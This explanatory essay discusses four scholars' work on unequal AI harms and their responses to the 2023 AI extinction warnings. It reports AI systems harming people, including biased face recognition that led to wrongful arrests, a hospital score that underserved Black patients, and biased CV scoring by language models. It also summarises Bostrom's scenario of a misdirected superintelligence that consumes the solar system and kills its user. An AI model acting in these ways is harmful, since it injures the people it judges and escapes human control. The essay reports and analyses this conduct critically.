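# Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Kate Crawford on unequal AI harms and extinction risk

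## Who are the four scholars, and what were the extinction warnings of 2023?

Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin, Kate Crawford and Joy Buolamwini are scholars of technology who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, especially those with the least power. Each has made this case in a book, the first published in 2018 and the latest in 2023. Also in 2023, some of the best-known scientists and executives in AI warned publicly that more advanced systems could end humanity. Critics replied that these extinction warnings overlook present harms, meaning the damage done by AI systems already in use, such as false arrests or wrongly denied care. The four scholars come from different disciplines and do not hold one common view of that dispute.

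### The scholars and their books

Safiya Noble studies how people find information and who shapes what they find. She has a doctorate in library and information science and holds a named chair in the social sciences at the University of California, Los Angeles, where she teaches gender studies and African American studies, according to UCLA's *Safiya U. Noble*. *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) examines why commercial search engines, above all Google's, which many people take for neutral indexes, return racist and sexist results. The book came out before chatbots were widespread, but Noble told Wakelee-Lynch in a late 2025 interview, *The Questions For AI*, that she had opened it by predicting that AI would be a major human rights issue of this century.

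Ruha Benjamin is a sociologist and the Alexander Stewart 1886 Professor of African American Studies at Princeton University, where she founded the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab. The lab brings students, organisers and artists together to challenge harms from technology, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Ruha Benjamin*. She traces her interest in inequality to the Marshall Islands, where she moved at 15. Her family lived with the American military community on Kwajalein Atoll, among golf courses and manicured lawns, near the poverty of Ebeye. "One requires the other," she told a Singapore audience in November 2026, Ong (2026) reports in *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI*. In *Race After Technology* (2019) she asks how products that look neutral, or even progressive, can reproduce racial inequality. She calls such technologies the New Jim Code, after Jim Crow,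 the segregation laws of the American South.

Crawford is a professor at the University of Southern California and holds a visiting chair in AI and justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Much of her work traces physical things. She and Vladan Joler made *Anatomy of an AI System*, a diagram of the full life cycle of an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. The Museum of Modern Art in New York has since acquired the diagram. *Atlas of AI* (2021) covers the whole industry, from mines and factories to vast collections of data, and examines what AI requires and who is harmed by it. Crawford uses the term "extraction" for the taking of minerals, energy, labour and data for AI while other people bear the burdens.

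Joy Buolamwini is the computer scientist of the four. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that uses research and art to expose harms from AI. PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026) introduces her as the League's founder and as "a poet of code", a title she gave herself. Her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), part memoir and part explainer, examines how racism, sexism, ableism and colorism (prejudice based on skin shade) enter the making of algorithms and leave many people exposed to their errors. She calls people whom AI systems have harmed or could harm "the excoded".

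### Bias, race and intersections

Algorithmic bias means that a system's errors or outcomes are systematically worse for some groups than for others, whether or not anyone intended it. Buolamwini encountered a simple case of bias in errors as a graduate student at MIT. In TIME's 2023 interview *Joy Buolamwini*, she recalls that AI projects she built for her courses worked less well on her own darker-skinned face than on the faces of lighter-skinned classmates.

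Bias in outcomes is harder to see. In Singapore, Benjamin gave the example of the British exam system during the Covid-19 pandemic. Students could not sit their A levels, the exams that decide university entrance, so the authorities used a predictive algorithm to grade them. According to Ong, Benjamin said that students from working-class and more diverse schools got lower grades than wealthier, whiter students. A system like this could predict well on average and still be unfair to a strong student at a school with a weak record. Benjamin argued that the data carry existing inequality into the prediction, and that using an algorithm makes the result look impersonal.

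Critical race scholarship, which developed in American law schools, studies this kind of process in institutions, including how rules that never mention race can keep racial disadvantage in place. Noble applies this reasoning to the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. She told Wakelee-Lynch that Wall Street may not have set out to find African Americans, since it was running computational models on American consumers. But the models' data reflected decades in which banks and sellers had shut Black families out of loans and neighbourhoods.

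Intersectional analysis means studying people by combined categories, such as Black women or darker-skinned women, because single categories can miss a disadvantage. It comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 article *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, which starts from a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession, it laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The women said that the seniority rule continued the company's past discrimination.

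The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. They objected that theirs was not purely a race claim, but the court would not let them combine the two grounds, for fear of creating a "super-remedy" that Congress had never intended. Because it considered women and Black people separately, the court missed a pattern that was obvious when looking at Black women.

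Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads. A car from any direction can hit someone standing there, or several cars can hit her at once, and the skid marks may not show which driver injured her. She argues that Black women sometimes suffer discrimination that white women and Black men do not, so adding together those groups' experiences won't reveal it.

Another of her cases shows the statistical problem with analysing smaller groups. A Black woman named Moore sued Hughes Helicopters over promotions. In the years at issue, white men held at least 70 per cent of the first-level supervisory jobs, and Black women never held more than 2.2 per cent. The court refused to let Moore represent all women, so she had to argue from figures for Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting two of them would have brought the group up to its expected share, and the court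 declined to find discrimination on numbers that small. Finer categories can reveal disparities that averages hide, but each category has fewer people to count. Anyone who tests an AI system group by group faces the same trade-off.

The label "feminist and critical race scholars" fits the four to different degrees. It fits Noble best, since she wrote a 2016 article titled "A Future for Intersectional Black Feminist Technology Studies". Benjamin draws openly on Black thinkers such as W.E.B. Du Bois and Ida B. Wells-Barnett, though her field is the sociology of science, technology and medicine. The Social Science Research Council's *Ruha Benjamin* also lists an affiliation with Princeton's gender and sexuality programme. Buolamwini shares the concerns and uses intersectional categories, but she trained in computing and is best known for testing commercial products. The label fits Crawford least.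 Inequality is a major theme of *Atlas of AI*, but so are the environment, labour and undemocratic government.

### What counts as an existential risk

The idea behind the extinction warnings predates the AI systems that prompted them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

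Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks on two scales, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which may be one person, a local population or all of humankind. Intensity is either endurable or terminal, where terminal means that the victims die or never recover the prospect of a life they would want. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Only a risk that is both global and terminal is existential, though Bostrom says plainly that an "endurable" global disaster can still be horrible. Genocide is terminal but local, so the destruction of an entire people, such as the Native American nations he mentions, does not meet the definition.

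Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a later version of his definition, Bostrom adds permanent stagnation, a future that turns out flawed beyond repair, and the ruin of a future that had begun well. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants who had evolved into another species would still count. Philosophers have kept adjusting the wording. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if people were living equally well on other planets.

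Bostrom gives such risks their own category because of the future they would prevent. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the second difference was far greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

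Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers included AI. He imagined people building a superintelligent machine and giving it the wrong goal by mistake. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

### March to May 2023

This worry had been discussed in philosophy papers, and in 2023 it made headlines because language models, the systems behind chatbots, were improving rapidly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

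The first of the three main events was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI. The letter is dated 22 March, and more than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered it. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The signatories also wanted new regulators, ways of marking AI-generated content, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

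The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction". Its signatories asked whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, automate away all jobs, and develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter thus mixed harms already in view with a fear of losing control altogether. Its first note likewise cites both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of large language models.

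Prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Few people at the leading laboratories signed. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release and, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged, someone had maliciously added false names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions China's president, Xi Jinping, as one of the false names. By 5 May the institute was reporting 27,565 signatures.

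On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, announced that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had acted very responsibly. His near-term fears were convincing fake images and text, lost jobs, and "bad actors" who would be hard to stop. He also feared that machines might become smarter than people. He had once thought that was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He said that scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it.

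The third event came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, a law or a new agency. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The aim was to let people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies sign together. Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such worries only in private.

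More than 350 people had signed when the statement appeared. This time they included the heads of the leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton also signed, as did Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the March letter. Other signatories included Bill Gates and people from well outside computing, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the US congressman Ted Lieu. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement itself does not mention present harms, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage that people around the world already feel from AI. In the release, Hendrycks names malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks.

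Other critics, including Gebru and Bender, responded immediately. The two and their co-authors issued DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on 31 March. Bender also replied to the one-sentence statement on the day it came out (Goudarzi, 2023).

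## How do they show that AI harms fall unequally?

Gebru measured present harms for years before she criticised the warnings of 2023. In 2018 she and Buolamwini published a test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software is still the standard example of a system that works much worse for some people than for others. Noble, Benjamin and Crawford seldom run tests like this. Their evidence comes from search pages, hospital records, mines and warehouses, so it has to be assessed differently.

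### Unequal error

Buolamwini began the Gender Shades project in 2016 as her master's thesis at MIT, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Before testing any product, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two collections of faces that researchers already used to test face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other, so a product could perform poorly on darker-skinned people and still score well on either.

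Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the typical skin colours in the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the human range. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because "Black" covers many shades and racial categories change from country to country. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. For gender they used only "female" and "male", as the products they tested did, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people.

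In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The error rates were:

| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
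| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The error rates of 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men come from different products, IBM's and Face++'s respectively, though people often quote them as if they came from one. Each is the highest error rate that any of the three products had for that group. IBM's own gap was slightly wider, at 34.7 per cent against 0.3. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so skin colour alone can't explain its errors.

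The bottom row shows how an average can hide a high error rate in one group. In an invented test of 1,000 faces, the product gets 35 per cent wrong in a group of 200, which is 70 errors, and 1 per cent wrong among the other 800, which is 8. The overall error rate is 7.8 per cent, so the seller can advertise the product as 92 per cent accurate. If the first group made up only 44 of the 1,000 faces, about the share of darker-skinned women in one of the older collections, the same product would make about 25 errors and look 97.5 per cent accurate, even though its error rate for each group had not changed.

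Splitting the results by gender or skin tone alone shows only part of the disparity. IBM's error rate was 20.3 per cent for all women and 22.4 per cent for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Crenshaw had found the same pattern in employment law.

Picture quality could have explained the gap, because the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. There Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. Picture quality therefore did not fully explain the gap, although Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that facial shape or styles of dress and hair might matter as well as skin.

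All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. When tested on the same portraits in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM only halved its gap, from 34.4 to 16.7. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only answers given with at least 99 per cent confidence. Counting every answer gave a rate of 17 per cent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Public naming probably helped, though nobody had earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos.

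Guessing gender is a different task from face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. In face recognition, a false negative misses a true match, so a phone might not unlock for its owner. A false positive matches two different people, which can lead police to arrest the wrong person. In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards agency, found that false-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

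The pattern persists in much better software. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results updated in March 2025, uses good-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm to make about three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall, then compares how often they occur in each group. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* says the best-performing system wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 in about one in 50. Across the ten best systems, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

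In a newer example, *Face Recognition*, by NIST scientist Grother (2026), charts one algorithm's false matches among men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and about one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana.

These ratios are imprecise. There are fewer photographs of narrowly defined groups, country of birth is an imperfect substitute for race, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can be mistaken for a software error. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. The direction of the gap is well established, but its size on street cameras is uncertain because nobody has a large, labelled collection of poor-quality surveillance images to test with.

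### Ranking for profit

Noble's best-known example comes from her book *Algorithms of Oppression*. Around 2010, she searched Google for "black girls" while looking for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. The query contained no sexual words, but the first page of results was full of pornography. Searches for Latina and Asian girls also returned sexualised results. Noble saved the pages and analysed them much as other scholars might analyse newspapers or films, asking who appeared, in what role, and who gained from it.

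Noble's explanation starts with Google's business. The company ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which favored those who could afford to build networks of links and tune a site for the search engine, as the pornography industry could. Google also auctioned advertising space beside the results, so advertisers could bid on keywords that name groups of people. Black girls didn't have the money or numbers to compete for the words that described them. Noble concludes that a search page is closer to an advertising product than to a library catalogue.

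Noble doesn't deny that users' behaviour affects search results. But if results simply reflect what most people who type those words want, a majority's tastes determine how a minority appears, including to children from that minority. She also points out that Google could change the results, and did. By August 2012, after Google updated its ranking system, pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", though Latina and Asian girls fared less well.

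That change is good evidence that the ranking was a choice. It can't show how much of the original page came from advertising, links or clicks, because Google keeps its formula secret and Noble studied it from outside using a small number of searches.

For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for more than 2,000 real people's names and recorded the advertisements that appeared. A name given mostly to Black babies was 25 per cent more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record, whether or not the person had one. An employer looking up an applicant could see that advertisement. The company buying the advertisements told Sweeney that it had supplied the same wording for both groups of names. She suggested that Google's system might have learned from clicks. If users clicked "arrested?" more often beside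 Black-sounding names, the software would show it there more often, even if no one at either company intended it.

### Neutral-looking proxies

Benjamin's term "the New Jim Code" covers deliberate discrimination, but most of *Race After Technology* concerns designers who wanted to be fair or hadn't thought about race. One example is Beauty AI, a 2016 contest whose organisers promised impartial judging by machine. About 6,000 people sent in photographs. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, and only one had visibly dark skin.

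A more serious case involves a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. They choose those patients using commercial software that scores all their patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of roughly 50,000 patients at one large hospital, about 6,000 of them Black, and published the results in *Science* in 2019 as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

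The software scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race, and it predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient. Black patients more often faced obstacles to reaching a doctor, and doctors may also have treated them differently. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

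Patients with risk scores in the top 3 per cent were put into the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent by their measure.

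*Science* published Benjamin's commentary, *Assessing risk, automating racism*, in the same issue. She objected to the idea that Black patients "cost less". She argued that they are valued less and that the spending figures reflect this. The phrase "cost less" makes what the researchers had found about the hospitals sound like a fact about the patients. She also noted that the study was unusual. Outsiders can often see that a system's results are unequal, but they rarely get the inputs, predictions and outcomes that would show why.

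This case shows the cause of a disparity more clearly than any other here. Obermeyer and colleagues identified the single decision that produced the disparity, and when they changed it, most of the disparity disappeared. That success also limits how far the case supports Benjamin's larger argument, because choosing a better target for the score did not address why the hospital had spent less on Black patients.

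### Extraction

The harms described so far fall on people whom AI systems judge or describe. Crawford adds people who may never use these systems. In *Atlas of AI* she visits Silver Peak in Nevada, where a company pumps up brine to extract lithium for batteries. She also writes about the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, where miners digging tin for the solder in electronics have ruined land and seabed. Class and geography matter here at least as much as race. *Anatomy of an AI System*, her diagram with Joler, compares incomes along the Amazon Echo's supply chain. They estimate that a child working in a Congolese mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made in one day in 2018.

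Tin and lithium also go into cars and phones that have little to do with AI, so AI causes only part of that damage. The labour Crawford describes is more closely tied to AI. People label images and check software's answers for very low pay, often while the customer believes a machine is doing the work. In January 2023, two years after her book, TIME reporter Billy Perrigo documented such work in Kenya. Workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT.

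Data centres affect the neighbourhoods around them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened one in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, to train its chatbot, Grok. It is near Boxtown, a mostly Black district that formerly enslaved people founded after the Civil War. The local grid couldn't supply enough power quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. The company had no air-pollution permit, and the county health department had accepted that temporary turbines did not need one. The charity disagreed, and in June it gave notice on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, that it intended to sue. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

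The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, in a county that already had poor ozone levels. Nobody knows how much illness they have caused. Boxtown has long been near a refinery, a power station and other heavy industry. The city commissioned air tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels, but critics replied that the tests had left out ozone. The case still documents the distribution that Crawford describes, because people all over the world can use Grok while the turbines' exhaust goes into the air of a poor part of one city.

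### Would better data remove the problem?

The evidence is mixed on whether better data would correct the first three mechanisms. The Federation of American Scientists credits Microsoft's rapid improvement after *Gender Shades* to a more balanced set of training faces, and reports that some companies greatly reduced the racial gap in their recognition systems within two or three years. At other companies, the ratio of error rates between groups stayed the same or grew, even as total errors fell.

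A balanced collection of faces is also hard to build. One collection included equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. It isn't obvious that "Asian" should be one group, either. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in some experiments balanced data still gave unequal results, and occasionally an unbalanced collection gave fairer ones.

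Researchers have also found bias in language models, which have learned from far more data than any face system. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues asked five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned names that suggested a race and a gender, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from the name. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower than comparable white men. At a typical cut-off for hiring, these differences would shift a candidate's chances by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The companies have since replaced these models with newer ones.

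That gap is much smaller than the one in *Gender Shades*, and it is partly reversed, since women did better than men. The study also tested invented applications rather than counting people who lost jobs. But small differences add up when many employers use the same few models, and averaging results for Black men and Black women can partly hide a penalty for the men.

In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford argues that bias is a symptom of a deeper problem, the power to sort people into categories and act on the result. She discusses Diversity in Faces, a collection that IBM assembled after *Gender Shades* from about a million photographs people had posted on Flickr. IBM labelled the photographs with measurements of the face and skull. The subjects had not agreed to help train face recognition. In trying to make the technology more accurate for darker-skinned people, IBM took more data from everyone and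 revived the practice of measuring heads, which has an ugly history in racial science. Crawford would rather ask whether anyone should build a given classifier at all.

Her view is hard to test, and it can understate the value of repairs that help people, such as correcting the cost formula so that a sick patient gets a nurse. But the hospital case supports her on one point, because the spending records were accurate and more of them would only have made the software reproduce the pattern more precisely.

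An accurate system can also do unequal harm because of where people use it. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly flags one shopper in 1,000, whatever their race. A chain that installs it only in Black neighbourhoods, and scans 10,000 faces a week, will wrongly flag about ten people a week there and nobody elsewhere. Between 2012 and 2020, employees at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, followed and confronted customers whom face recognition software had wrongly matched to shoplifters, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the harm partly to the company's decision to use the software mainly in non-white areas, and also to poor photographs and untrained staff.

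Police practice can make a bad match worse. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly covered face and officers steered the victim towards identifying him. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, mostly of Black people. One white grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Perfectly accurate software would have spared both of them, but it would not help Uyghurs in China. The authorities there use face recognition to track them because of their ethnicity, so fewer errors mean closer surveillance.

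## How have the four answered the extinction warnings?

Buolamwini gives by far the most explicit answer, in a chapter of *Unmasking AI* (2023) about presenting *Gender Shades* in New York in 2018. MIT Technology Review printed part of the chapter when the book came out. At a corporate sponsor's dinner during the conference, a guest urged the researchers to use AI to tackle the world's hardest problems. The speech reminded Buolamwini of a student project in Ethiopia, where she had built survey software for a campaign against trachoma, a disease that can cause blindness. The tablets had no keyboard for Amharic, which most users needed, and she began to wonder why local programmers weren't doing the work.

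From that memory she turns to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters try to work out where their money or effort will do the most good. She met it as a student at Oxford and at first found it enticing, but came to think that it "values scale over intimacy" and neglects injustice. Some of its supporters moved from funding bed nets to longtermism, which stresses what people today owe to the trillions who might live later. Buolamwini shares the concern for descendants, which is an old one in many cultures, but thinks protecting them means dealing with "present and addressable dangers".

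### Buolamwini's argument

Joy Buolamwini opposes putting AI into weapons, but she does not believe that AI systems "pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents". She argues that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". Software already identifies innocent people as suspects, and a self-driving car that fails to track a pedestrian can kill without being superintelligent.

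The word "sentient" makes the opposing view look weaker than it is. Bostrom's imagined machine, which turned the solar system into a calculating device, needed great ability and a badly chosen goal, but not feelings. Buolamwini knows this kind of argument, since she retells his later version about a system that makes paper clips. She objects to its influence on students who will one day hold powerful jobs, but she doesn't say which step in it fails.

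She also writes that if the companies fear their tools could end humanity, they could show it by not releasing them. This is a fair test of an executive's sincerity. The usual defence, which may be self-serving, is that a rival would release something similar anyway, so a cautious company would give up its influence and change nothing. Even an insincere executive can be right about a danger, though, and some signatories of the one-sentence statement, such as the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, did not have a chatbot to withhold.

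When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked Buolamwini about superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, she replied that the "x-risk" that concerned her was the risk of being excoded, meaning harmed by AI systems. Examples in her book include hospital triage software that leaves a patient without care and a screening program that keeps a tenant out of a home. She writes that anyone can be excoded, but that people whom society already marginalises are at greater risk.

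This rests on the idea of structural violence, which the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung introduced in 1969 to describe the harm institutions do by keeping people from meeting basic needs. A death from tuberculosis might have been unavoidable in the eighteenth century, but he counts one today as violence if medicine could have prevented it, even though nobody attacked the patient. Buolamwini writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly," and by Galtung's test the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could do violence too, if it kept a sick patient from care that the hospital was able to give.

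Galtung's idea gives Buolamwini a good reason to count a denied treatment alongside a shooting, but it does not make being excoded an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. A refused transplant may kill one patient, and a biased system may harm millions, but neither ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Buolamwini's claim is about which dangers deserve such an urgent name. Someone could accept it and still want to know how likely a catastrophe that would do either is.

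Buolamwini also applies the word "excoded" to people harmed in very different ways. In an interview with Syed (2023), *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she used it for both Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face match when she was eight months pregnant, and the actor Tom Hanks, after someone used an AI copy of him in an advertisement. This breadth supports her point that nobody is immune, but it makes the term a poor guide to which harms are worst.

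Finally, she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding to kill. She worries partly about bias, because an armed robot might mistake some civilians for combatants more often than others. But she told Syed that such machines would be extremely dangerous even without bias, and that four-legged robots with guns "haunt my sleep".

Buolamwini endorses the proposals of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which has sought a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia had both resisted binding rules.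 Buolamwini presents the ban as a way to prevent killing by AI without making what she calls the "hyperbolic jump" to sentient machines that destroy humankind. People who fear such machines also have reason to want the ban.

### Does being real make a harm more dangerous?

The second step of the argument is the weakest. Knowing that a harm is already happening doesn't tell us how large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI system is certain to harm 1 million people and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The second system's expected death toll is 1 per cent of 8 billion, or 80 million. That is 80 times the number of people the first system harms, and most harms of the first kind are less bad than death. The two numbers would be equal if the chance of extinction were 1 in 8,000.

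Buolamwini objects to weighing "hypothetical people who do not yet exist" against people AI is harming now. Her objection doesn't apply to this example, because everyone in it is already alive.

Hinton made a comparison of this kind in the summer of 2023. He had told CNN that the concerns of Gebru, his former colleague at Google, "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (Rolling Stone India, 2023, reprinted from the American edition) reports that he stood by this when the magazine asked. He said the possibility that digital intelligence would replace people as the "apex intelligence" was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

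Hinton was answering a question about Gebru, two months before Buolamwini's book appeared, so he and Buolamwini were not debating each other. But Buolamwini takes the opposite position in the same article. She says lives are at stake "not because of some super intelligent system" but because people rely too much on technical systems. Hinton's sentence compares how bad two things would be but gives no probability for the one that hasn't happened.

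Buolamwini could reply that the probability is negligible. At one in a million, the expected toll in the example falls to 8,000, far below the million people the other system is certain to harm, but the chapter gives no argument for a probability that low. She could reply, more plausibly, that nobody can know the probability because there are no past cases to count. That is a real problem for anyone who calculates an expected toll from an assumed 1 per cent and treats the result as a finding. But an unknown probability may be high or low, so it can't support her claim that existing systems are more dangerous.

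A better reply starts from her word "addressable", because what matters for a budget is how much danger the money removes. A programme that cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent would save 800,000 lives on average. If the same money could spare all 1 million people the certain harm, it would help more people, but whether it did more good would depend on how badly the system would have hurt them. Present harms often have known remedies, such as changing what a hospital score predicts. Researchers know much less about how to reduce the danger from a system that does not yet exist.

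She can also refuse to set priorities by adding up good and harm. A man jailed because of a false match has a claim to release, and the police can't answer it by saying that their time would do more good elsewhere. On this view, justice owed now should not be traded for a larger total good, which fits her complaint that effective altruism neglects injustice. Hinton's position is compatible with this, since a state can free the man and still study extinction risk.

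Concern for justice can also support the warnings. A company that exposes everyone to even a small chance of death without asking them wrongs them. Buolamwini should recognise this kind of wrong, because she ends her book by asking that people have "a voice and a choice" in the algorithmic decisions that shape their lives.

### Noble, Benjamin and Crawford

The other three have said less about extinction, and mostly indirectly. Noble appears in the Rolling Stone article, which ends with some things that she, Buolamwini, Gebru and two other researchers "all want us to know". One, in the magazine's wording, is that language models are not sentient and won't become so. Noble's own remarks there are about search results and her suspicion that Google scanned library books partly to train its software. A direct reply from her to the statement of 30 May 2023 is hard to find.

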